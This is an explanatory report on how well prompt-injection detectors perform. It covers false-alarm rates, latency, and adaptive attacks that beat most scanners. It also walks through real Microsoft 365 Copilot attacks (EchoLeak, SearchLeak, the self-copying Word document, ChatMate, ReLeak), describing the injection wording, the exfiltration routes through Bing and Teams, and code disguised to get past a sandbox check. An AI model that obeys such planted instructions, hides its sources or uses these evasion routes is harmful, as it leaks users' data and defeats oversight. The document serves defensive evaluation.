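Prompt Guard passed only three of the 339 harmless texts. Its detection rate was 97.1%, but it also flagged most of the harmless texts outside that set. The researchers found that Protect AI's detector gave extremely high weight to the word "ignore" in a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

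Li and Liu reduced this problem in PIGuard by finding the tokens that their first version wrongly associated with attacks. They tested the model on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so every token the model flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing combinations of these tokens, added the texts to the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The share of NotInject texts it wrongly flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing model on the new texts lowered the false alarm rate only to 31.9%.

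NotInject is a stress test, so its results don't predict how often a scanner will interrupt ordinary work. A model wrote the test's sentences to include suspicious words, which are rarer in most business mail. But some departments use such words routinely. IT staff write about overriding settings and ignoring warnings, and the security team may forward examples of real attacks. Li and Liu warn that their test may understate the problem in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

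Newer filters can do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several models on NotInject, most of which look for harmful content in general. Granite, the most affected, wrongly flagged 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the texts with one or two trigger words and 2.7% of those with three. ShieldGemma flagged none of the texts, but a version of it caught only 18% of harmful requests in BELLS-O, so it may have done well on NotInject because it rarely flags anything.

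### What false alarms do to an agent

An agent needs tool results to do its work, so one false alarm can make a whole task fail. If the scanner removes the search result that contains a client's address, the agent can't send the client's invoice. Nasr and colleagues measured this effect in AgentDojo. Their results table has no false-positive rates, but it gives the share of tasks that an agent completed for its user with each detector. These are the results for an agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the success rate of one fixed attack template.

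| Detector | Tasks completed | Static attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks as before. Prompt Guard 2 hardly reduced either task completion or successful attacks. Model Armor, a commercial product from Google, had the worst balance in this test, reducing completed tasks by 15 percentage points and successful attacks by only two.

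The detectors could help even less when a model already resisted the attack. None of the static attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini without a detector, so Protect AI's detector could not improve that result. Adding it still reduced the share of tasks the model completed from 72% to 42%. The adaptive attacks in the same study did succeed against GPT-5 Mini, so the model may still need protection.

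Nasr and colleagues say the detectors had higher false-positive rates than the other kinds of defences they studied. They doubt that even the small protection some detectors gave would remain if the detectors were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. Protect AI's detector also sometimes mistook the secret data the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it, which made the theft impossible. The researchers left those cases out of their attack success rates.

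Detectors built on large language models can be far more accurate than these small classifiers, at least in their developers' own tests. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a general-purpose model to find injections and remove them before an agent reads the text. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless texts and missed 0.13% of injections. A detector based on DeBERTa wrongly flagged 28.4% and missed 22.0%. The 28.4% is close to the false-positive rate Liu found for Protect AI's detector on tool results. Even at 0.56%, scanning a million harmless texts a day would produce 5,600 false alarms daily.

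### How much delay do the checks add?

Vendors advertise delays of under 17 milliseconds to about 200. Independent tests of Lakera Guard measured longer delays, 710 milliseconds in Li and Liu's 2024 study and 210 in BELLS-O. The BELLS-O figure includes the time requests took to travel from a single server in the United States. Vendors may leave travel time out of their figures, although employees still have to wait for it.

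A delay of a fifth of a second is hardly noticeable when an employee asks a chatbot one question, but it matters more when the assistant has to check many texts. At 0.21 seconds each, checking the payroll manager's forty emails one after another would take more than eight seconds. Lakera claims its scanner can handle a book-length request in under 200 milliseconds, which would avoid most of this wait.

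Dropbox uses Lakera Guard in its AI products, many of which send prompts of more than 8,000 characters. Dropbox says in *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* that several of its product teams were concerned about the delay from checking these long prompts. It worked with Lakera to make the average check on them seven times faster, and also sent Lakera examples of false positives. The forty emails in the payroll case would be much longer than these prompts, at roughly 200,000 characters.

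Checks by large language models are much slower. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check that compares an agent's tool calls with what the user asked for, and reports results for several models at a 1% false-positive rate. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of the attacks in OpenAI's test and took a median of 1.5 seconds. GPT-5 caught 99.8% but took a median of 4.0 seconds, and 5% of its checks took longer than 6.7 seconds. The fastest model took a median of 1.2 seconds but caught none of the attacks at that false-positive rate.

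All of these medians exceed Copilot Studio's one-second limit, so with the default setting most tool calls would go ahead before the verdict arrived.

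## Do the detectors hold against attackers who adapt to them?

The detectors mostly fail against attackers who adapt to them. In an October 2025 study, later presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Nasr and colleagues used an automated attacker that repeatedly revised its injections. It beat Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard 2 and Google's Model Armor in at least 90% of test cases. PIGuard did better but still failed in 71%. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

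### How the attacks worked

The study covers twelve published defences. Four are detectors, three change the wording of the prompt, three train the model to resist known attacks, and two (DataSentinel and MELON) depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposed some versions of an injection, scored how well each one worked, selected the best, and updated its approach before trying again. In the payroll case, the attacker would send the supplier's email to a copy of the manager's assistant, see what the assistant did, and rewrite the hidden passage until the assistant leaked the salary data.

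The researchers attacked the detectors with a search program. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new versions of the attack text, and a second model rated the results from 1 to 10. The program could make up to 800 tries in each of 80 AgentDojo cases, which involved office chat, travel and workspace tasks. After each try, it received the agent's actions, whether the detector had flagged the text, and the detector's confidence. For some of the other defences, including DataSentinel, the researchers trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it when they worked. They also gave that model the part of the defence's paper that explains the method.

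The researchers deliberately chose these conditions to favour the attacker. They wanted to find out whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much work it would take. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails as soon as the secret leaks.

The table gives the attacker's success rate for two of the models the researchers tested as agents. The number of tries is the median across the successful cases.

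| Defence | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tries | Success, GPT-5 Mini | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

Static tests had given little warning of this. PIGuard, for example, had stopped every fixed attack in the same benchmark.

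Each detector's contribution is the difference between its result and the first row. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Protect AI's detector and Model Armor each protected the agent in only about one case in ten. Model Armor helped more with GPT-5 Mini, which was already harder to fool. PIGuard helped most, protecting each agent in more than one case in four. The researchers left some cases out of the results for Protect AI's detector, and with 80 cases or fewer a gap of several points can easily be chance, so its 81% doesn't mean that it made GPT-5 Mini less safe.

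MELON reruns the agent with a neutral prompt and compares the tool calls. An attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time against an agent running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, even though this comparison should be hard to beat by rewording alone. When the researchers told the attacker how MELON works, it found injections that took effect only in the user's real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

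To beat DataSentinel, the attacker had to pass the secret-key check and make a model do a different task from the one its user had set, such as detecting spam instead of judging the mood of a text. The attacker passed the check in every case, and the model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as if there had been no defence. During training, the attacker did very badly at first, found a few partial successes about halfway through and then improved quickly, so a shorter test would have made DataSentinel look strong.

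The defences without detectors did no better. Spotlighting, which marks text so a model can tell trusted material from untrusted, let through as few as 1% of the static attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. A buyer therefore can't avoid this weakness by choosing one of these defences over a scanner.

### The human contest

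Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, which combined ten models with five defences and various office tasks. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again if the injection failed. Shorter injections earned more points. Nobody told the participants that some agents had a defence, or which one.

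Participants beat every challenge at least once, with hundreds of successful injections against the detectors alone. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the participants as a group succeeded in all of them, the best individual in 75%, and the program in 69%. The comparison somewhat favors the group, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the program had a single run.

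The success rates for individual submissions were much lower, and some look odd. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, 12.8% of submissions worked without a defence and 32.5% worked with Protect AI's detector switched on. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. The gap probably arose because participants differed in skill and often resubmitted injections that had worked. MELON had the clearest effect. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked with MELON. Participants still found 69 injections that beat MELON, so it seems to have made attacks much harder for people without preventing them.

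### Disguised text

Hackett and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether an attacker can alter a known injection's spelling or characters until a scanner misses it. They presented the study, *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, at a workshop in August 2025. Four of the five researchers work for Mindgard, a security testing firm, and all five are at Lancaster University. Mindgard has a commercial interest in showing that defences need testing, though the vendors all agreed to publication.

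The researchers altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, using twelve ways of disguising characters and eight ways of swapping or misspelling words. They counted an attack as successful if the detector labelled the altered text harmless. Nasr and colleagues used a much stricter test, in which an agent had to carry out the attacker's task.

| Detector | Missed with no disguise | Missed with disguised characters | Missed with altered words |
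|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Prompt Guard (2024) | Under 1% | 70% | 3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guard (jailbreaks only) | 13% | 73% | 65% |

Microsoft's Prompt Shields missed 72% of the disguised injections, but it also missed 41% of them undisguised, so the disguises probably account for less than half of those misses. For the second version of Protect AI's detector, disguises seem to have raised the miss rate by only about four percentage points.

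No detector did well against every kind of attack. Prompt Guard caught nearly all the injections with altered words but missed most of those with disguised characters, while the second version of Protect AI's detector did the reverse. A company that tested only one kind of disguise could therefore have chosen a detector that missed most attacks of the other kind.

These weaknesses are also the easiest to fix. A scanner that normalises characters before scoring should stop many of the disguises. The researchers told vendors about the weaknesses between February 2024 and April 2025, so current versions may do better. Some of the altered prompts may not have worked as attacks. The researchers checked for this, but say it needs more rigorous measurement.

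### Why a malicious request can look like ordinary business

Normalising characters doesn't help against an injection that contains no strange characters or suspicious words. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected were of this kind, and presented the attacker's task as a routine step in an office procedure rather than openly telling the agent to ignore its user. The researchers concluded that detectors couldn't catch such texts without flagging many more harmless ones.

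The supplier's second email, which scored lower than the IT department's harmless notice, had the same advantage. An adaptive attacker is in effect searching for more emails like it. Detecting more of the well-known attacks doesn't make that search much harder, because the attacker is moving away from them and toward normal correspondence.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) found this pattern in attacks on AI search systems, where someone plants text in a document to make the system favour it. Prompt Guard 2 did well on two kinds of attack that contained explicit injection-style markers, with F1 scores (which combine missed attacks and false alarms) of 96% and 81%, but failed on three other kinds. The two attacks that worked best against the full search system got past all three ready-made scanners tested.

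Better training could help scanners with wording, but some of the information they need isn't in the text. Suppose an email says that the finance team needs last month's salary totals sent to an outside auditor by Friday. This may be true, but checking it would require knowing whether the company uses that auditor, whether the sender has the authority to ask, and whether the payroll manager wanted her assistant to do anything beyond summarising her mail. A scanner that receives only the email has none of this information and would have to guess from the tone.

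According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), "AI firewalling" products, which sit between an agent and the outside world and classify incoming text as malicious or harmless, don't usually catch fully developed attacks. OpenAI says detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that read like a colleague's follow-up about a staffing project. In testing, the email worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time when the user made one particular request.

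OpenAI draws its alternative from customer service. A company expects some callers to lie and doesn't rely on its staff to spot every one, so it limits how large a refund an employee can give and flags suspicious messages. For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for untrusted content combined with an action that could do damage, such as sending information to a third party. If the assistant is about to transmit something it learned in the conversation, a mechanism called Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

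Safe Url is also a detector, but its task is easier because software can check whether data from the conversation is about to leave more often than it can check the intent behind an email. OpenAI's argument is weaker as evidence because it gives no detection rates for the firewalls it criticises, and because OpenAI sells the agents whose built-in protections it recommends. The adaptive tests still support its main claim, but they don't support dropping scanners altogether, and OpenAI itself scans for injections as one of several layers of protection.

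### Would a real attacker do as well?

The 90% figures come from an attacker who could see the detector's confidence after every try. The dishonest supplier wouldn't have that feedback. If his email produced no salary data, he wouldn't know whether the scanner had blocked it, the model had ignored it or the manager was away.

Hiding the scores makes attacks harder, but other results suggest it isn't enough. The contest participants saw no scores and didn't know there was a detector to beat. Prompt Shields gives customers only a label, and Hackett and colleagues got most of their altered injections past it. They also used Protect AI's free detector, which reveals its scores, to work out which words mattered most, and changed those words in attacks on Prompt Shields. Seven of the eight methods for altering words did better with this help. Across all eight, the average success rate rose from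 about 64% to 70%.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested direct injections, in which the attacker is the user, with an automated attacker that had no inside access to the target. The campaigns ran for up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that depended on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds before failing, so they would have passed a test that stopped at round 200. Only a filter on the model's output held throughout, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easiest to build when developers know exactly which secret must not get out, but a company's mail contains too many secrets to list.

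An attacker can also test an attack before sending it. Anyone can download Protect AI's detector or Prompt Guard 2, and anyone with an Azure account can send text to Prompt Shields. A criminal who expects to steal valuable data could subscribe to the same assistant the victim uses and refine the email there, without leaving a trace in the victim's logs. These tests would be less reliable if the victim had tuned its scanner or written its own rules, which is a modest reason to do so.

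The number of tries an attacker gets matters more than the scores. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with a new detector built at Perplexity, which runs an AI agent for web browsing. They started with injections that attackers had placed on real websites and some from an older benchmark, and ran 1,024 tasks with an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When an attack failed, another model rewrote the injection based on what the agent had done. The first try in the table is the original injection.

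| Tries allowed | Success without the detector | Success with the detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% | 10% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. It cut successful attacks by two-thirds when attackers could try once, but by only a tenth when they could try 64 times. It also wrongly flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

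A user would have had little chance of noticing the more serious attacks, those that made the agent change something rather than give a false answer. With the detector in place, 194 of these attacks succeeded, and in 182 of them the agent also finished the user's task correctly.

The choice of model made a larger difference than the detector did. Without any detector, the same adaptive attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 31% of tasks, and in only 8% of tasks that required the agent to change something. A company that builds its own agent may therefore do better to spend money on a more resistant model than on a detector, though Copilot customers have less choice of model.

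Most real attackers today probably use attacks like those in the first row of the table. Across the seven agents that Chen and colleagues tested, the original injections worked on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. This fits the view of Nasr and colleagues, who call detectors a "useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy". Detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Nasr and colleagues also warn against expecting much from several detectors in a row, because their attacks still worked against combined guardrails.

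### Are the commercial products stronger?

A vendor could object, with some justification, that Protect AI's free detector and Prompt Guard 2 are small public models, whereas its own product has a larger model, private training data and rules on tool calls. Prisma AIRS, for example, may not use Protect AI's free model.

However, the two commercial products in these studies did not consistently outperform free detectors. Model Armor did no better than Protect AI's free detector when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent, though it did better with GPT-5 Mini. Prompt Shields missed more undisguised injections than three of the four free detectors that Hackett and colleagues tested on them. Both results date from 2025. The 2026 adaptive tests described here cover research detectors and defences in experimental set-ups, not Lakera Guard, Falcon Guardian or Prisma AIRS. A vendor that believes its product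 would do better could pay an outside team to attack it for a few weeks and publish the method and result.

A larger, newer model might also make a better detector, and Chen and colleagues tested sixteen of them. Of those that answered every page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall accuracy, but it wrongly flagged about one clean page in seven. Of the injections that models followed while working on a task, the same models flagged 74% when asked only to inspect the page. A separate check, even by the same model, can therefore catch injections that the first call misses, at least until the attacker starts writing injections to fool both.

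### Can vendors retrain their way out?

Vendors collect new attacks and retrain their scanners on them. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this is enough, based on a decade of experience with image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of manipulated images made classifiers resist those manipulations and little else. Classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when training continually generated new attacks against the current version of the classifier, and even then mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

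Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, applied this lesson to a detector for web agents. They first trained it on about 177,000 examples, then ran an automated attacker against it. The attacker had up to five tries per example, a memory of what had worked before and access to the detector's reasoning. The researchers retrained the detector on the successful attacks, ran the attacker against the new version and repeated the cycle.

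Cao and colleagues got the best results in this group of studies. When they allowed the attacker ten tries, it succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases. They also ran an adaptive attack from PIArena, a separate testing platform, on 1,700 examples that had little in common with the training data.

| Detector | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 92% |
| Prompt Guard | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 46% |
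| WARD, larger version | 3% |

PromptArmor had missed about 0.1% of injections in its developers' own tests. It can run on different language models, and a weaker one might explain part of the collapse, but the result is another reason not to rely on a developer's own figures. The same caution applies to WARD, whose developers ran all of these tests. Ten tries is also a small number. The attacker in the study by Nasr and colleagues usually needed more than ten even without a detector, and the Perplexity detector's failure rate was 70% after 16 tries and higher after 64. WARD may well be a real advance, and an outside team could check by allowing several hundred tries per case.

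Cao and colleagues also tested injections aimed at the detector itself, written to make it label an attack harmless. WebAgentGuard, an earlier detector, caught 85% of the injections in their main test but only 23% when they added such a message to the page's code. WARD caught all of them, but only after training on such messages. Without that training, one version of WARD missed more than four-fifths of the attacks in one of the tests. Attackers can target a detector that processes text like a language model as well as the assistant it protects, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor has tested for this.

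### Classifiers that did withstand long attacks

The best evidence that a classifier can withstand attackers who adapt to it comes from defenses against jailbreaks. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. The first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's prompts and another to check the model's replies. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed.

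In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that design further and developed three successors. They offered bounties for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
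|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found no universal jailbreak. The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It held up far better against determined attackers than any injection scanner in the studies above, which shows that classifiers don't always collapse under adaptive attack.

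This result is still not proof of security. At the rate of the two-stage system in the third row, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about two vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic was testing its own product, though it paid outsiders to attack it.

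This success carries over only partly to injections. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them, so Anthropic can describe the forbidden material in advance and train a classifier to recognise it. No similar description exists for injections, because the same request can be legitimate or malicious depending on who makes it.

Jailbreakers also need long, accurate technical answers, and disguising a conversation well enough to fool a classifier tends to make the model perform worse. In one experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32% and 49% under two kinds of disguise. This matters much less to injection attackers, who may need just one tool call with the right file name and address. They also need to succeed only once, on one employee's assistant,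 whereas the bounty hunters had to find a method that worked on a whole list of questions.

Outside companies also can't copy part of Anthropic's design. The production system starts with a probe that reads the model's internal activity while it writes, which only a company that runs the model can do. The probe adds almost no computation and makes different mistakes from an ordinary classifier. Microsoft or OpenAI could build something similar into their assistants, but CrowdStrike or Check Point could not add it to Copilot.

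Judging an exchange as a whole does apply to prompt injection. Attackers had beaten Anthropic's first system by splitting information between the prompt and the reply so that neither looked harmful alone. They found about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt in a classifier that saw both together. An injection detector could likewise compare the user's request, the retrieved content and the planned tool call. Copilot Studio can send all three to an outside product, but Microsoft 365 Copilot has no documented way to do so before it acts.

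## What do the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot show about scanning?

Microsoft's built-in filter did not stop EchoLeak in 2025 or any of the three ReLeak attacks that the same research team disclosed in December 2026. In the summer of 2026, other researchers found three more ways to make Copilot leak or falsify company data. An outside scanner could have received most of the malicious texts before Copilot did, but it might not have recognised them as malicious. Improving detection also worked poorly as a fix in the one case with a detailed public timeline.

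### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of the startup Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and disclosed it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. The attacker only had to send an employee one email, from any address, and the employee didn't need to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material and follow the instructions in it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker could then get anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chat messages, other emails and company files.

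The email had to get past several safeguards:

- **The built-in filter** should have stopped the email before the model read it. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, and the filter let them through.
- **Link removal** should have deleted outside addresses from Copilot's answer, but it missed some ways of writing them. The researchers used an image address, which a browser loads without a click.
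- **A list of approved image sources** should have stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server. A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request, so it passed the data on.
- **Source references** should have shown the employee which email Copilot had used. The email contained an instruction not to mention it.

Only the first of these safeguards is a scanner. Ravia thinks detecting such an email is inherently difficult, "though not completely unattainable", because its instructions could easily be meant for a person. He adds that good training data for this kind of filter is scarce.

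A mail filter with an outside scanner would have received the email earlier, but the wording would still have looked innocent. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, looks for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, so it would probably have missed this email, though this is an inference rather than a test result.

Ravia argues that one strong warning sign was that the email came from outside the company but directed the model to information inside it. He calls this an "LLM Scope Violation". A product could look for that combination instead of suspicious wording, but it would still have to distinguish the attack from a supplier's ordinary request for last month's order numbers.

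Ravia's report promotes guardrails that Aim Labs built for this purpose and says they could protect Copilot as well as other assistants. It gives no detection or false-positive rates and doesn't explain how the guardrails would connect to Copilot, which has no documented way to insert an outside product between retrieval and the model.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Ravia doesn't describe what Microsoft changed.

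He also wrote that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft now offers customers a setting, still in preview, that blocks Copilot from using outside email and would probably prevent the attack.

### SearchLeak

In June 2026 the data security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that needed one click. The malicious text was in a link that started a search in Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details, company files and login codes among the data an attacker could steal.

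The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out that ordinary phishing and web filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a real Microsoft address. A scanner that checked only retrieved content would not have received the injection, because it arrived as part of the search request. The Next Web reports that the attack worked despite the extra guardrails in the enterprise version of Copilot, but does not specifically mention the injection filter.

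SearchLeak combined the injection with two older kinds of web flaw, one in how Copilot's page cleaned up its output and one that made a Microsoft server contact an outside address. The data left through Bing. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it a severity score of only 6.5, and had dealt with it by the time of disclosure.

### The self-copying Word document

In the attack disclosed in July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, hid instructions in a document that an employee might use as a source when drafting a report with Copilot in Word. Copilot changed figures in the report and copied the hidden instructions into it, though nothing was stolen. If a colleague later used that report as a source, Copilot could do the same to the colleague's document, even without Måløy's original document.

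*Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version of the attack in which Copilot halved the numbers in a financial report. The employee couldn't see the attack's instructions on the page, but Word passed them to the model as ordinary text.

Måløy reported the attack on March 6. His account, En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), includes an unusually detailed record of what Microsoft tried:

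| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 3 | Microsoft releases a new way of editing with Copilot |
| April 9 | Måløy confirms that it stops his original wording, then succeeds with a different task |
| July 14 | Microsoft switches to a newer model, GPT-5.5 |
| July 15 | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, on the even newer GPT-5.6 |
| July 28 | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

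Måløy's summary doesn't mention the built-in filter, so it is unclear whether the filter checked the documents and missed the instructions or never checked them. He withheld the exact wording because Microsoft had no robust fix. In the meantime, he advised customers to treat outside documents as untrusted and to review the sources and Copilot's drafts carefully. Reading the sources is weak protection against hidden text, but comparing a draft's figures with the originals should help.

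### ChatMate

Rubrik, another data security company, disclosed the ChatMate attack in August 2026. When an employee asks Copilot about a malicious document, the attacker gains a live connection to her session. The attacker can then send Copilot new prompts, read the full answers and decide what to ask next.

The attack used Copilot's ability to write and run code, which it needs for jobs such as analysing a spreadsheet. The code runs in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be isolated from the network and the machine it runs on. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a safety layer that refuses code that seems to examine the sandbox. The researchers got the same code through by presenting it as a harmless task. In rare cases, Copilot inspected the disguised code first and declined to run it.

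This safety layer evaluates code by its apparent purpose, so it has much the same weakness as a scanner that evaluates an email by its wording. In introducing the attack, Lahav doesn't say whether the injection filter checked the malicious document. The researchers escaped the sandbox through CVE-2026-32193, a flaw with a severity score of 8.8. The details of Microsoft's fix are unclear.

### ReLeak

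Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed the team's three new zero-click attacks on December 3. Each one starts like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. The attacks differ in how the data gets out:

- **An image in the answer.** The browser loads the image through Bing, and Bing's servers pass the data to the attacker.
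- **A file that Copilot creates.** Copilot saves a document containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's background software later processes the file and sends the data out.
- **Code that Copilot runs.** The code gets past the sandbox's network restrictions and sends the data directly.

The file route worked even after the conversation had ended. In the Russian article *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), Antipov (2026) reports that in tests the data left one to eight minutes later, whether or not the employee opened the file. Antipov also notes that Microsoft promised in its documentation that the code sandbox had no incoming or outgoing network traffic.

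*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of the three attacks. Neither Faisal nor Antipov explains how the emails got past the protections. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the eighteen months since EchoLeak.

To find the weaknesses, the researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. This process is close to the adaptive loop that Nasr and colleagues used in their experiments, but its target was a commercial product whose filter gives no scores. Antipov doesn't report how many attempts the agents needed, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

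### Could an outside product have seen the attacks?

The answers in this table are inferences from what each kind of product can receive, not test results. A product that receives a malicious text may still fail to recognise it as malicious.

| Attack | Product that could have received the malicious text | What an outside product could have seen of the result |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail filter | A browser request to Microsoft Teams |
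| SearchLeak | Mail or web filter that reads the text inside links | A browser request to Bing |
| Word document | Scanner for downloaded or stored files | Changed figures and copied instructions in a new file |
| ChatMate | Scanner for downloaded or stored files | Probably only Copilot's logs |
| ReLeak, image | Mail filter | A browser request to Bing |
| ReLeak, created file | Mail filter | The new file, for a few minutes before the data left |
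| ReLeak, code | Mail filter | Probably only Copilot's logs |

None of the thefts required the employee's computer to contact the attacker's server. The computer either contacted a Microsoft service, which passed the data on, or played no part in sending the data. A network product that blocks suspicious addresses would therefore have found none to block. It could have found confidential data in requests to Bing or Teams, but only if the company let it decrypt that traffic and the attacker hadn't disguised the data.

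Products on the employee's computer have a similar problem with attacks that continue after the first step. Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, sent most of its commands from the attacker's server after the victim clicked. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that tools on the victim's side could not detect the theft, because the first prompt didn't reveal what the attacker would ask for later.

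A mail filter had the best chance against EchoLeak and ReLeak, since it would have received the email before any request to Copilot. A file scanner had a better chance against the Word document than the table suggests. The document's instructions had to keep working after being copied from one file to the next, so once the company found one infected document, it could have searched its storage for the same passage. The search would work less well if Copilot reworded the passage each time.

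To catch the created-file version of ReLeak, a scanner would have needed to check each new document within minutes and treat files made by the company's own assistant as suspect. The Copilot Studio hook covers only custom agents, so it would not have helped with any of these attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot Studio agents can also run code in this way, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed that the ReLeak flaws affected them.

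### Better detection or fewer ways out?

Willison attributes EchoLeak to the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. A scanner tries to reduce exposure to malicious text, but it has to recognise each new attack to do so.

Microsoft's two attempts to fix the Word attack show how hard it is to stop. Neither fix was simply a new scanner, but both still let Copilot read the hidden text and relied on the assistant to resist the instructions in it. The first stopped one wording of the attack but not another, and the second seems to have lasted a day.

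Closing a route that data could leave by works however the attacker words the email. If the sandbox has no network connection, for example, code running in it can't send data out. Microsoft's three ReLeak fixes appear to work this way, since each dealt with a flaw in a particular route. Microsoft fixed the code route on September 17, the created-file route on November 11 and the image route on November 15. There is no public explanation of exactly what changed, and it is too early to tell whether the fixes will hold.

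Fixing one route for leaking data may leave a similar one open. SearchLeak sent data through Bing, and Microsoft had dealt with it by mid-June. By August 20, Cato had reported another route through Bing that didn't need a click. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. New features also add routes, and two of the three ReLeak routes used Copilot's abilities to create files and run code.

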